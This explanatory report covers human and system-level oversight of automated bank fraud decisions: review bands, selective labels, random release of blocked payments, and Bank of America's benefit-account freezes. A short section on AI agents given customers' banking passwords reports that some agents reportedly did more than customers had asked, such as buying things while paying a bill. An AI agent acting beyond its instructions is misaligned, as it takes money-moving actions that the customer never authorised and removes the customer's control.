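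Automation bias is also hard to prove in a particular case. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) discusses a hiring system that invites three of ten women and four of ten men to interview. By the developer's standard, the gap is evidence of unfairness, but the person overseeing the system may be free to judge it differently. Without an agreed right answer, no one can easily show that the system swayed that person unduly. Fraud cases do have a right answer, but a bank that upholds a block may never learn it. If an analyst agrees with 95% of the model's blocks, the model may be very good, or the analyst may just be clicking "confirm". The bank could find out more by hiding the score in a random sample of cases and checking whether the analyst's decisions change.

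Some research is more favourable to reviewers. *FiFAR* (Alves, Sampaio and colleagues, 2023) cites De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) as evidence that people can correct a model's mistakes in specific cases. It also cites Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022) on fraud in online shopping, where a model's advice may make human decisions faster and more accurate. On balance, a bank can't assume from this research that its analysts are better or worse than its model, so it has to measure how well they perform.

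### The review band

Analysts can't review every payment, so a bank has to choose which ones to send them. Banks usually send the payments that score between their thresholds for approving and blocking, a range called the review band.

The cost formula extends to this choice. Suppose a review costs r and always gives the right answer. It is then cheaper than either approving or blocking a payment when the probability of fraud, p, is in this range:

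r ÷ C_FN < p < 1 − r ÷ C_FP

If a review costs £3, a wrong block £20 and a missed fraud £1,980, the bank should review payments with between a 0.15% and an 85% chance of being fraudulent. This range narrows if reviewers make mistakes, and narrows further if the bank is short of staff. If a review costs more than £19.80, no payment is worth reviewing, because the bank would do better to block or approve it outright.

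The band of uncertain scores should surround the threshold for acting, which depends on how bad each kind of error is and is often far below 50%. Chowdhury and Tanvir count a missed attack as ten times as bad as a false alarm, so their system investigates any alert with at least a 9% chance of being an attack. As an extra safeguard, it also investigates "uncertain" alerts, defined as those scoring between 45% and 55%. This safeguard never changes a decision, because all of those alerts are already above 9%.

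At the invented bank, a band between thresholds B and A would contain 8,142 payments a day, of which 150 are fraudulent. The table compares this band with other arrangements. Analysts take ten minutes per payment, or one minute if they decide every payment. They recognise 90% of frauds and wrongly reject 10% of genuine payments, except in the last row, where they reject 10% of payments at random.

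| Invented bank, one day | Analysts needed | Frauds caught | Genuine payments blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| People decide every payment | 2,083 | 900 | 99,900 |
| Model alone, threshold A | 0 | 700 | 1,998 |
| Model alone, threshold B | 0 | 850 | 9,990 |
| People approve each block at threshold A | 56 | 630 | 200 |
| Review band between B and A | 170 | 835 | 2,797 |
| Same band, analysts who guess | 170 | 715 | 2,797 |

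With skilled analysts, the band catches nearly as many frauds as threshold B and blocks far fewer honest customers. At £3 per review and £20 per wrong block, adding the band to threshold A saves money if a missed fraud costs more than about £300. Lowering the threshold to B instead saves money only if a missed fraud costs more than about £1,066. But if the analysts guess, the band saves money only when that cost exceeds about £2,700. The band's value therefore depends almost entirely on whether analysts can tell fraudulent payments from honest ones where the model could not.

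Alves and colleagues tested a similar band on applications to open bank accounts. Their model declined the 5% of applications with the highest scores. The next-highest went to randomly chosen analysts until the team had no capacity left, and the system accepted the rest. They counted a missed fraud as about 19 times as bad as a wrongly declined applicant. The model alone had a loss of 918 units, and adding analysts cut this to about 750. Letting analysts review up to 50% of applications instead of 20% hardly reduced it further. When the analysts relied heavily on the model's score, the loss was about 815, so roughly two-fifths of the benefit of adding them was lost.

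These results are weak evidence about real analysts, because all 50 analysts were synthetic. The researchers generated each decision by taking the correct answer and changing it with a probability that depended on the details of the application and sometimes on the model's score. A synthetic analyst would therefore tend to distinguish a genuine application from a fraudulent one even if the two were identical on paper, which no real person could do from the form alone. The experiment therefore doesn't refute the premise about a reviewer who has the same information as the model. It is better evidence of what reviewers could add if they had information that the model lacked.

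The design also did little for honest applicants. Analysts saw only applications below the top 5% of fraud scores, most of which the model would have accepted anyway. They could find missed frauds, but they could not help honest applicants whose scores were in the top 5%. Review did not make the system fairer either. The model alone wrongly declined applicants in one age group about three times as often as those in the other, and the gap was slightly wider with a mixed team of analysts.

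Alves and colleagues also tried learning to defer, methods in which software learns from past decisions which cases to give to people and which to leave to the model. Their versions predicted each analyst's likely errors and assigned cases accordingly. For the mixed team, this did worse than random assignment, perhaps because the data contained too few frauds to show each analyst's weaknesses. In a follow-up, *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (2024), analysts saw only the cases an alert model had flagged, with false positive rates of 5% and 15%. Those rates may suit account applications, but at the invented bank they would flag 49,950 or 149,850 genuine payments a day, enough to occupy about 1,040 or 3,120 analysts.

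### When a phone call changes the answer

A reviewer is most likely to improve on the model's decision by finding information the model didn't have. Suppose the model flags a £2,000 transfer to a new payee. It may be impossible to tell from the data alone whether the payment is fraudulent, but an analyst who phones the customer can learn within a minute that the customer didn't make it. The premise that a person with the same information would not decide better may still be true, but it doesn't apply here because the analyst has better information.

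If the only useful question is "Did you make this payment?", the bank doesn't need an analyst to call the customer, because it can ask faster and more cheaply through its app. An analyst is more useful when the answer needs a conversation. For example, a customer tricked into sending money to a criminal will truthfully confirm the payment in the app. An analyst who asks what the money is for and how the customer met the recipient may uncover the fraud.

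Banks can test this from their own records by noting, for each decision an analyst changed, whether the reason was something outside the model's data, such as a call or a document. If analysts rarely learn anything the model didn't have, they are working as a slow and expensive second model. In that case, the bank should either give them the time and authority to make enquiries or stop presenting their approval as a safeguard.

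### Money-laundering alerts

Money laundering means passing criminal proceeds through the financial system so that they look legal. Banks use automated monitoring to look for it, but an alert first creates more work for the bank's staff rather than blocking the transaction. According to GAO's *Bank Secrecy Act* (2020), a report by the US Congress's audit office, American banks must generally report suspicious transactions of $5,000 or more to the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN).

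FinCEN's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2020) divides suspicious activity reporting into six stages, though banks don't have to follow them exactly. A bank runs a monitoring system, reviews its alerts, gathers more information on those that look real, and decides whether each resulting case needs a report. It records why it chose not to report some cases and files reports on the others. The bank has 30 days from first detecting the activity to file. According to Consumer Finance Monitor, the work can include a careful search of the bank's records and follow-up with the customer.

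The two premises about people don't hold here, because thirty days is plenty of time for a person to decide, and that person has information the monitoring system lacked. It therefore makes sense for a person to approve each report, even at a bank that lets software decline card payments by itself.

False alerts also affect customers less than wrongly blocked payments do. A false alert takes up an analyst's time, but the customer may never know about it. If dismissing a false alert costs a bank $10 and overlooking a reportable case costs it $990, the threshold formula gives 1%, so the bank should review even alerts that are 99% likely to be false. Blocking payments at the same threshold would ignore the harm to customers whose legitimate payments are stopped.

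Most alerts appear to be false, based on the available figures. According to a discussion of transaction monitoring on the website of Swift, the network that carries payment messages between banks, about 70% to 95% of alerts are false and 2% to 10% lead to a report. The discussion uses "false positive rates" to mean the share of alerts that are false, not the share of genuine transactions that are flagged. It also warns that the data are difficult to collate. At the invented bank, the share of blocks that are wrong is within the same range, at 74% for threshold A and 92% for threshold B. A share that is tolerable when analysts review the alerts is much harder to defend when every false alert stops an honest customer's payment.

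The Bank Policy Institute, an American banking association, reported similar results in its survey *Getting to Effectiveness*. The participating banks reviewed about 16 million alerts in 2017 and filed more than 640,000 suspicious activity reports, or about one report for every 25 alerts. This ratio is rough because the alerts concerned only money laundering while the reports also covered fraud, which makes the alerts look more productive than they were. Several alerts can also lead to one report, which makes them look less productive.

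FinCEN uses another figure from the same survey, the 42% of cases that lead to a report. A case is an alert that has passed a first review. If 4% of alerts and 42% of cases end in a report, about one alert in ten becomes a case. FinCEN estimated that deciding on a case takes 20 minutes on average, but said it lacked the data to estimate the cost of the first review, where analysts dismiss most of the false alerts.

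Bank Policy Institute (2024) estimated that each suspicious activity report takes 21.41 staff hours, compared with FinCEN's estimate of 1.98. FinCEN's figure matches its 2020 totals, which leave out alert review, and this omission helps explain the gap. The association used data from 15 large banks and divided all the hours spent on alerts, investigations, drafting and quality checks by the number of reports filed, so its figure includes time spent on alerts that didn't lead to a report. Its method is better for measuring the work that false alerts create, although it represents banks that want the burden reduced. US financial institutions filed 4.7 million suspicious activity reports in the 2024 financial year, according to ABA Banking Journal.

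None of these figures measures how much money laundering the systems find. An analyst may dismiss an alert about a real criminal, and a report records only a suspicion. In the 2017 survey, law enforcement followed up with banks on a median of 4% of suspicious activity reports. Yet GAO estimates that 72% of investigators at six federal agencies used banks' reports in their work between 2015 and 2018. These findings are compatible because investigators can search the reports without contacting the bank, and GAO counted investigators who used any reports, not the share of reports that proved useful. GAO's figure also covers routine reports of large cash transactions.

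Banks may have another reason to put up with false alerts. Speaking for the industry, Baer told a US Senate committee in 2018 (*Testimony of Greg Baer*) that bank examiners judge large banks by what they can count, such as alerts and reports, rather than by whether the reports help to catch anyone. This is one side's account, but if he is right, a bank that raised its alert threshold to spare its analysts would look less diligent to its examiners, even if it missed nothing important.

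Computer Weekly reports that DBS, a Singapore bank, chose to supervise its money-laundering model, giving it some freedom to classify transactions, rather than approve its individual decisions. People can still approve reports under this arrangement. The software can select which of millions of transactions to review, and people can then decide which of those to report. But like Amazon's investigators, the people who approve reports never see the cases the model has missed.

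### Singapore's matrix of severity and probability

DBS used a method from PDPC's framework that bases the form of oversight on the harm a wrong decision could do. The framework's three forms are human in the loop, human over the loop (its main term for "on the loop") and human out of the loop, which here means nobody can override the system.

To choose a form of oversight, an organisation places its decision in a two-by-two matrix of the severity and probability of the possible harm. In the framework's worked example, an online shop recommends food. A bad recommendation does little harm because the customer can ignore it, so the shop can leave people out of the loop. The framework doesn't assign a form of oversight to the other cells. A footnote adds other considerations, including whether the harm is reversible, whether people can obtain recourse, and whether human involvement is feasible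 or meaningful. Its example of a case where approval by a person is not feasible is high-speed financial trading.

The matrix helps a bank separate actions it might otherwise group together as "the fraud model". A declined card payment usually does little harm, while a frozen account can leave someone without money for food. Even if the same score triggers both, they belong in different rows, and a bank that uses the matrix properly will consider requiring approval for freezes without having to slow down every card payment.

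The probability axis is harder to use because the framework leaves the calculation to each organisation. At threshold A, the invented bank could use its false positive rate, which is 0.2%, or the share of its blocks that are wrong, which is 74%. A bank that wanted to avoid hiring analysts could choose the 0.2% and put its system in the low-probability column. The 74% is more relevant to deciding whether someone should check blocks before they take effect, because the analyst would see only the payments the system had flagged for blocking.

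A single probability axis also cannot show the trade-off between wrong blocks and missed frauds, both of which can hurt customers. PDPC's example of Suade Labs, which sells regulatory software to financial institutions, addresses this trade-off better than the matrix. Suade normally tunes its model to favour false positives over false negatives, but its research found that some users wanted the reverse. It therefore keeps people in charge of that balance, and separately requires a person to act on the model's recommendations.

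The matrix also does not cover whether a person would decide better than the model, apart from a footnote that briefly mentions whether involvement is "meaningful". High severity and high probability are good reasons for a safeguard, but an analyst with two and a half minutes and the same data as the model is a poor safeguard. For an account freeze, the bank should also find out what an analyst could learn before the freeze takes effect, and how much money a thief could move in that time.

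Singapore has since added a separate framework for AI agents, which carry out tasks with some independence. It launched the framework in January 2026, according to Rahmat Lim's *Singapore launches new Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), and released a revised version in May, according to Global Biz Outlook's *Singapore Strengthens AI Governance with New Agentic AI Framework Update* (2026).

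## Counting wrong blocks when blocked payments leave no outcome

The case for system-level oversight depends on whether a bank can find out how many of its blocks are wrong. Missed fraud is easier to count because the customer usually spots the payment on a statement and complains. When the bank blocks a payment, no money moves and there is no charge to dispute, so the bank's records look the same whether it stopped a thief or an honest shopper.

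Researchers call this the selective labels problem. In *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018) describe it as a bias that arises when past decisions hide the true outcome of some cases, and warn that standard corrections for unrepresentative samples often fail here. These corrections typically give extra weight to observed cases that resemble the unobserved ones, but a bank that blocks every payment above its threshold has no observed cases above it to weight. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) notes a close parallel in medicine, where researchers can misjudge a diagnostic test if doctors check for the disease only in patients they chose for further testing.

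Selective labels also make it easier to justify lowering a threshold than raising it. At threshold A, the invented bank approves the 8,142 payments that score between A and B. It eventually learns that about 150 of them were fraudulent, so it can work out how many more fraudulent and honest payments threshold B would have blocked. A bank already at threshold B blocks those payments and has no record of how many honest customers it would spare by moving back to A.

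### Late reports and unreported fraud

Even missed fraud takes time to count. *The Importance of Future Information in Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2022) measured the delay in one working system, which blocked only 1% of defrauded cards within an hour of the first fraud and 30% within a day. Most of the rest took up to a week or ten days. If the invented bank discovered its 300 daily misses at that pace, it would know about only 90 of them a day later and would calculate its recall as 700 ÷ 790, or 89%, when the real figure is 70%.

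According to *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026), delay makes an estimate out of date but does not bias it if neither the delay nor the choice of which labels arrive depends on the model's decision or the true answer. Fraud detection does not meet this condition, because the delay depends on whether the payment was fraudulent. *Evaluating the Efficacy of Instance Incremental vs. Batch Learning* (2024) notes that labels for fraudulent payments arrive quickly, while a bank can usually confirm a genuine payment only after a fixed period.

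Banks therefore wait before judging a model. In *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models*, a 2018 talk about fraud control at the online payment processor Stripe, Manapat allows 60 days for disputes to arrive. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) says windows of 120 days or more are common in payment systems.

Some fraud never comes to light, partly because some customers rarely check their statements, according to *On some studies of Fraud Detection Pipeline and related issues* (2022). *Fraud Detection via Bayesian Positive-Unlabeled Learning with Gaussian Processes and Multilayer Networks* (2026) therefore treats a case with no confirmed fraud as unlabelled instead of genuine. In its model, each fraud has the same probability, η, of going unrecorded. If η were 10%, the invented bank would record only 270 of its 300 misses. A single value of η is doubtful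 for card payments, though, because a customer is more likely to notice a missing £2,000 than a missing £4.

### Retraining on the model's own blocks

When banks retrain a model, they commonly label all the payments they blocked as fraud. At threshold A, one day's training data would then contain 2,998 payments labelled as fraud (2,698 blocked payments and 300 misses), and two-thirds of them would be genuine. The new model would learn to block genuine payments like these. If the bank tested the model against the same labels, the bank would count the old wrong blocks as successes.

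In *Prisoners of Their Own Devices* (2022), Pombal, Saleiro and colleagues simulated this practice using more than 500,000 real applications to open accounts at a large bank. About 1% were fraudulent. The researchers, several of whom worked at the fraud-detection company Feedzai, trained a model, labelled every flagged application as fraud, and used those labels to train and test the next model. Each time, they set the threshold so that the false positive rate would appear to be 5% to a manager relying on the bank's own labels. Measured against the real outcomes, the rate roughly tripled during the experiment and reached 30% for older applicants.

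Pombal and colleagues also tried setting separate thresholds for older and younger applicants to equalise their false positive rates, but the gap still tended to widen as wrong labels built up. Discarding old training data brought the apparent and real error rates closer together but increased the disparity between age groups. The simulation may exaggerate how fast a model deteriorates, because it never corrects a wrong label, whereas a real bank would learn of some from complaints. It is still strong evidence that a bank should not treat its own blocks as proof of fraud.

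Leaving blocked payments out of the training data causes a different problem, because the data then contains very little of the fraud that the old model was good at catching. Manapat describes retraining a model a year later with the same method and inputs and getting much worse results. The main cause was that the earlier model had been blocking payments all year, which changed the data available for training. He says that fraudsters had also changed their behaviour, but not enough to explain such a large decline.

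### Evidence from customers and analysts

Stripe's *Payment fraud detection*, a guide for businesses, says that the false positive rate is hard to measure precisely, but that data on declined payments and customer service reports "give you an idea" of it. Each source of evidence misses some customers or misclassifies some payments.

The most direct method is to ask customers whether they made the blocked payment, but not everyone answers. Suppose the invented bank contacts the customers behind 135 randomly chosen blocks, 90 reply, and 75 of those (83%) say the payment was genuine. The share of wrong blocks in the whole sample would be 56% if the other 45 payments were all fraudulent, and 89% if they were all genuine. Some replies will also be wrong. A thief who has taken over the customer's phone will say yes, while an honest customer who doesn't recognise a shop's registered name may say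 no.

A successful retry is good evidence of a wrong block if the customer passed an extra check and never disputed the payment. However, Stripe says customers often don't try again after a decline at checkout. Others pay with another bank's card, and the first bank never finds out. Counting retries therefore misses many wrong blocks, and it can also include some fraud because thieves try again too.

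Complaints undercount wrong blocks even more. If 2% of the 1,998 customers wrongly blocked each day complained, the bank would receive about 40 complaints a day. A fall to 30 might mean the model had improved, or customers had given up complaining. Complaints are more useful for detecting a sudden fault, such as a badly written new rule.

Appeals, in which customers formally ask the bank to reverse a decision, are even more selective. If the bank receives 50 appeals and upholds 40, it can infer little from that 80% success rate about the other 2,648 blocks. Customers with strong evidence are more likely to appeal, and few people appeal over a purchase as small as a coffee. A bank can learn more from appeals about frozen accounts, because customers who can't reach their money have a strong reason to appeal. But an honest customer may still lose an appeal because they lack the right documents.

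If analysts start with the highest-scoring alerts, their labels will make the model look more precise than it is. *Designing fraud-prevention systems that keep analysts in the loop* (2026) recommends that they also audit samples of the payments that software approved or blocked on its own. Drawing these samples at random solves the selection problem. The analysts should also contact the customers, so they don't rely only on the model's data.

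### Random release at the invented bank

With random release, a bank lets through a small random share of the payments it would have blocked and waits to see which ones customers dispute. At threshold A, releasing 5% of the 2,698 flagged payments means releasing about 135. If 100 prove genuine, the estimated share of wrong blocks is 100 ÷ 135, or 74%. The usual 95% margin of error is:

1.96 × √(0.74 × 0.26 ÷ 135) ≈ 0.07

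The true share is therefore probably between 67% and 81%. The bank can also estimate recall. If 26% of its 2,698 flagged payments are fraudulent, it is catching about 700 frauds, and with 300 reported misses its recall is about 70%. Given the margin of error, recall could be between about 62% and 75%.

The drawback is that about 35 frauds go through. Unreported fraud also introduces a small bias, because the bank counts any undisputed payment as genuine. If customers failed to report four of the 35 frauds, the estimate would rise to 77%.

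The table shows what higher precision would cost if each missed fraud costs £500 and each wrong block costs £20. The net cost subtracts the £20 saved on each genuine payment that the bank would otherwise have blocked.

| Release at 5% | Payments released | Margin of error | Frauds let through | Net cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One day | 135 | 7 points | 35 | £15,500 |
| Four days | 540 | 4 points | 140 | £62,000 |
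| Thirty days | 4,050 | 1.4 points | 1,050 | £465,000 |

One day's release costs £15,500 and is easy to justify because it gives the bank its only estimate of how often it blocks honest customers that is unbiased apart from unreported fraud. Continuing for a month is much harder to justify. If the true figure is anywhere between 67% and 81%, threshold A costs less than approving everything as long as a missed fraud costs more than about £90. If a missed fraud costs £500, a more precise estimate would not change the choice of threshold A over approving everything. The bank could instead spread its 135 releases over a month by letting through about one flagged payment in 600.

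The strongest objection to releasing blocked payments at random is that it risks customers' money. The risk is small for a £30 card payment that the bank refunds promptly, but releasing a transfer of someone's life savings would be reckless. The bank should exclude large transfers and instead phone a random sample of the customers who tried to make them, even though the resulting estimate will be less certain.

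### Stripe's published method

Manapat starts with the same 5% release, using invented figures. Of 1,000,000 payments, 100,000 score above the blocking threshold, and Stripe releases 5,000 of those. If 4,000 prove fraudulent, each represents 20 similar payments, so there were about 80,000 frauds above the threshold. Another 10,000 frauds scored below it, which gives a recall of 80,000 ÷ 90,000, or 89%. When Stripe retrains the model, it leaves out the payments it blocked and gives each released payment a weight of 20.

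Releasing a uniform 5% of blocked payments wastes money on ones that are almost certainly fraudulent. In the refined version, Stripe releases many payments that score just above the threshold and very few with the highest scores, perhaps one in 1,000 or one in 10,000. It weights each released payment by 1 divided by its probability of release, so a payment with a 20% chance of release counts as five. This can save a lot of money. At threshold B, the invented bank could release about 54 payments scoring between B and A for each fraud it let through, but only about four scoring above A.

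Stripe can use these records to estimate how any number of new models or thresholds would have performed, including a higher threshold that blocks fewer payments. But the weights can make the estimates unstable. A single released payment with a weight of 10,000 can shift them sharply when it enters or leaves the 90-day window that Stripe uses for monitoring. Manapat recommends repeatedly resampling the records to see how much the estimates vary.

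If the bank makes a new 5% draw for each attempt, a thief who tries a card ten times has a 40% chance of getting at least one payment through. Manapat proposes deciding once per payment session whether to release every attempt or block them all. He suggests this mainly because the statistics require independent events, but it also closes the loophole.

Stripe may have changed the method since 2018. ByteByteGo's *How Stripe Detects Fraudulent Transactions Within 100 ms*, a summary of the company's published material, says Stripe has developed proprietary ways to estimate what would have happened to blocked payments, but doesn't describe them. Stripe's *How we built it* claims that the company's fraud system, Radar, wrongly blocks 0.1% of legitimate payments, without explaining how Stripe measured this. It also says that roughly one payment in 1,000 is fraudulent. At those rates, about half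 of Radar's blocks would be wrong even if it caught every fraud.

### A scam victim who insists on paying

All these measures depend on classifying each payment as genuine or fraudulent, which is sometimes hard. Suppose a customer tries to send £5,000 to a criminal posing as a builder. The bank blocks the transfer and phones the customer, who truthfully confirms having requested the payment and insists on making it. The block is wrong if "genuine" means that the customer authorised the payment, but right if it means that the customer would still want to pay after learning who the recipient was.

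The classification can also change over time. A bank that relies on confirmations would record a wrong block that afternoon. If it had released the payment, it would record a missed fraud a month later, when the customer realised that no builder was coming. If ten of the 100 "genuine" payments the invented bank released were scams that customers had authorised, the estimated share of wrong blocks would fall from 74% to 67%, so the choice of definition would matter as much as the sampling error.

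When a bank measures its model's accuracy, it should count a payment to a criminal as fraud even if the victim authorised it, because the model is meant to detect the criminal. How the bank should treat a customer who insists on paying is a separate question. People are entitled to make risky payments, and a bank that counts every regrettable purchase as a scam could excuse almost any block. If the bank still refuses a payment after the customer insists, it should record the refusal in a separate category and reclassify it only when it has evidence about the recipient.

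### AI agents with a customer's password

Suppose a customer gives an AI agent their banking password and asks it to pay the electricity bill. The agent logs in, and the bank blocks it. The customer wanted the payment, but the bank never agreed to payments made this way and may not be able to tell the agent from a thief's software.

Reuters and Axios reported on 22 October 2026 that major US banks were blocking third-party AI agents. According to Gulf News' *Major US banks block AI agents from accessing customer accounts*, some agents had reportedly tried to do more than customers had asked. Morgan Stanley began blocking third-party agents, although it said it had not seen rogue agents access its systems. JPMorgan Chase also restricted them. Citi does not let outside agents log in to customers' accounts but allows limited read-only access through approved providers.

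There is little evidence of harm. Gulf News found no confirmed reports of customers losing money, and IBTimes UK's *US Banks Block AI Agents From Customer Accounts* says the reports do not establish widespread unauthorised transfers. The number of attempts may also be small. Charles Schwab's chief executive said his firm was blocking attempts by major agents in the "tens and twenties" each week, according to IBTimes UK's *Unauthorized AI Agents Are Already Inside Bank Accounts*.

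A banking industry source told Reuters that an agent's activity can't automatically be called unauthorised if the account holder voluntarily shared the login details. But sharing a password doesn't mean approving everything the agent does. A customer may ask an agent to pay one bill and find that it has also bought something. If the bank stops the agent at login, it never learns whether the agent would have followed the customer's instructions, so these blocks have selective labels too.

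Banks also have a commercial reason to keep agents out. Business Today's *US banks clamp down on transactional AI tools* notes that an agent could automatically move a customer's idle cash to a higher-interest account elsewhere. A bank should therefore not report every blocked agent as a prevented fraud. It would be more accurate to count these blocks as access refusals, separately from the fraud model's errors, and to record how many affected customers say they sent the agent.

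### When an error estimate goes stale

Even a good estimate of wrong blocks describes only the past. If fraud at the invented bank halved, the share of wrong blocks would rise to 85%, outside the earlier estimate's margin of error.

*When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* (Deng, 2026) proves that old labels alone can't guarantee the current error rate. The same records could exist whether all of today's automated decisions are right or all are wrong, so a bank has to assume some limit on how fast errors can change. Deng's method adds an allowance for each day the evidence has aged, and lets software act alone only if the total stays below a chosen threshold.

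In one example, random audits of automatic approvals at an online shop found 85 errors in 6,643 cases, which put the upper estimate of the error rate at 1.906%, just under the 2% limit. The evidence was about 15 days old on average, so this approval rule would fail if the bank had to allow for the error rate rising by more than about 0.006 percentage points a day. Across the whole test on that data, software handled 84% of payments if Deng assumed no change in the error rate, but only 5% if the rate could rise by 0.05 percentage points a day, which is 2.5% of the limit.

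Deng's test never authorised automatic blocking on either of its two card-payment datasets. It allowed no more than 5% of blocks to be wrong, a limit the invented bank would far exceed, with 74% of its blocks wrong. Deng chose the 5% for illustration, and a bank could reasonably accept more errors for a block that the customer can clear in seconds. In other respects, the test conditions were easier than a real bank's. Labels arrived after three days in one dataset and three hours in the other, far sooner than most disputes. The simulated audits also revealed the true status of blocked payments, which a real bank would have to discover by releasing them or contacting customers.

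Some monitoring tools give faster warnings because they don't need labels. They can show that customers have started spending in new places or that more payments are getting high scores. But *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) explains that these tools detect only changes in the inputs. If thieves begin to imitate ordinary purchases and the overall pattern of payments looks the same, the tools will not detect the change.

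A bank can also estimate errors from the scores. If the invented bank's blocked payments have an average fraud probability of 26%, the bank expects 74% of its blocks to be wrong. This works only while the scores remain calibrated. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* warns that such estimates typically overstate a model's performance when the nature of fraud changes.

Customer confirmations are a better early warning, despite their bias, because many arrive within minutes. If the bank asks a random sample of blocked customers every day and the proportion who reply stays steady, a jump in the share who confirm the payment was theirs is a strong sign that wrong blocks have become more common. In the example where fraud halves, the total number of blocks falls by only 13%, which could look like normal weekly variation, but the share of genuine payments among them rises by 11 percentage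 points. A daily sample of a few hundred replies would probably reveal that rise within days. The bank could then run another random release to measure the change before managers decide whether to adjust or stop the model.

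## What customers lose when a payment or account is blocked

An estimate of how many blocks are wrong doesn't measure how much harm they do. The case for letting software act alone depends on a wrong block doing little harm and the bank correcting it soon. Both are usually true for a shopper who taps a second card when the first one fails, but they weren't for tens of thousands of unemployed Americans whose benefit accounts Bank of America wrongly froze in 2020 and 2021, some of them for months.

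### From a failed purchase to lost income

The mildest harm is usually a failed purchase. The customer pays another way, tries again or goes without. Sometimes the harm is far greater than the price of the purchase. If a bank declines a payment for a £30 train ticket, the customer may miss a job interview, but the bank's records will show only the £30.

Correcting a mistaken block takes seconds if the customer only has to confirm the payment in an app. Phoning the bank may take an afternoon, and an hourly worker may lose wages during that time.

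When a bank blocks a whole account, bills start to go unpaid. The cost depends on when bills are due as well as on how long the block lasts, so a single day can bring a late fee if rent is due that morning, and ten days may cost nothing if no bill is due. Losing access to income is worse, because the customer may have no money for food and may also be unable to use wages or benefits that arrive later.

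A wrong block also puts an honest customer under suspicion. This harm is hard to value in money, but it has practical effects, because the customer now has to prove their honesty to an organisation that has already acted against them. Finally, the customer may stop using the card or close the account. Of all these losses, this one most clearly costs the bank money, so the bank's own estimate is most likely to include it.

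How much a customer loses depends mainly on how long the block lasts, what other money they have, and how easily they can get the mistake corrected. Suppose the invented bank wrongly freezes the same number of accounts among salaried customers as among benefit claimants. The salaried customers can lift a freeze in the app, while the claimants have to post documents and wait.

| Invented bank | Salaried customers | Benefit claimants |
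|---|---|---|
| Accounts wrongly frozen | 200 of 100,000 | 200 of 100,000 |
| False positive rate | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Time to restore access | 1 hour | 30 days |
| Total time without access | 200 hours | 144,000 hours |
| Income out of reach, at £10 a day | almost none | £60,000 |

A manager who compared only the false positive rates would conclude that the bank treats the two groups equally. Even the total time without access understates the gap, since a salaried customer with savings elsewhere could get through 30 days without access more easily than a claimant with £40 in cash. To measure the gap, the bank would have to record how long each wrong freeze lasted and whether the customer had other money.

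### Bank of America's fraud filter

During the pandemic, Bank of America paid unemployment benefits for 12 US states on prepaid debit cards. Thieves stole money from many of the accounts. Customers reported the thefts, and US law required the bank to investigate each report. Until September 2020, its staff might compare the location of a withdrawal with the customer's home and habits, check cash-machine footage, or contact the customer.

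The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the US regulator for consumer finance, later settled with the bank. According to the CFPB's *Consent Order* (2022), claims surged over the summer, and on 28 September 2020 the bank began running them through an automated filter with three indicators. If a claim met any one of them, the bank rejected it without further investigation and froze the account.

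The filter was a fixed rule, and at least one of its indicators was very crude. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of California's *Order Granting Class Plaintiffs' Motion for Class Certification* (2025), which summarises evidence from a continuing lawsuit, reports that any claim about an unauthorised cash-machine withdrawal met the first indicator. The filter therefore stopped all such claims without distinguishing honest ones from dishonest ones, so its recall and false positive rate for them were both 100%.

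The bank did face a serious fraud problem. According to ABC7 News, the bank said impostors had obtained benefits, spent the money, and then reported their own spending as theft to get a refund. The CFPB agreed that a significant number of criminals had filed false claims. In court, the bank acknowledged that any fraud strategy will also flag some legitimate activity, and said it had to balance protecting legitimate customers against fighting fraud.

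In an internal presentation that September, the bank said that deciding which accounts were fraudulent would require "a detailed review of specific accounts, which given the volume, is unmanageable". The surge in claims explains why the bank could not investigate them all quickly, but not why it had to freeze the accounts in the meantime or why it made them so hard to reopen.

Between September 2020 and June 2021, the bank used the filter to reject about 188,000 claims from the customers covered by the order. The CFPB defined these customers as people whose claims the bank had wrongly rejected based on the filter alone and whose accounts it had then frozen or blocked. The figure therefore excludes any other claims the filter rejected. The order does not give the number of fraudulent claims stopped, so it is impossible to calculate the filter's precision or how many honest customers the bank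 turned away for each fraudulent claim.

The bank also applied the filter to more than 11,000 claims in California that it had already investigated and paid, and took the money back. The argument about volume is much weaker here, because staff had already investigated these claims before the bank overrode their decisions with a simple rule. Until at least December 2021, the bank corrected these reversals only for customers who asked.

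One of them, Kuang Ting Chong, had reported a $1,000 withdrawal in a city where he did not normally use his card. He said the bank investigated and told him in early September 2020 that his refund was permanent. A month later it took the $1,000 back, which left his balance below zero, so his new benefit payments went towards the debt. The freeze on his account lasted less than a week, but he waited 67 days to get the refund back, so counting only the days of the freeze would miss most of the harm.

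### Getting an account unfrozen

Customers with frozen accounts could not access their money, and the bank would not accept new benefit payments into those accounts. Until March 2021, the letters rejecting Californians' claims did not mention the freeze. From December, the bank sent a separate letter several days after freezing an account, though some customers never received one. The rejection letter described the account or claim as "the subject of fraud or suspicious activity", so people who had reported a theft learned that the bank might suspect them.

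To regain access, Californians generally had to prove their identity to the state's Employment Development Department, not to the bank. In July 2020 the department had about 1,400 staff for an average of 6.7 million calls a week, and in August it answered and resolved only 1% of calls. If every call had the same 1% chance of success, a customer would have needed 69 calls for a 50% chance of getting help. The bank had met with the department dozens of times that summer but introduced the filter without telling it first.

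The bank made exceptions for customers in particular hardship, but only if their complaints reached its executives through a politician, a lawyer, a legal aid group or the media. Two customers whose accounts were wrongly frozen in identical circumstances could therefore wait very different lengths of time, depending on whom they knew to ask for help.

Sworn statements by customers in the lawsuit show how long a correction could take.

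| Customer | Reported stolen | Days frozen | Days from claim to refund |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lindsay McClure | $1,003 | 55 | 57 |
| Candace Koole | $8,760 | 77 | 96 |
| Azuri Moon | $1,800 | 91 | 164 |

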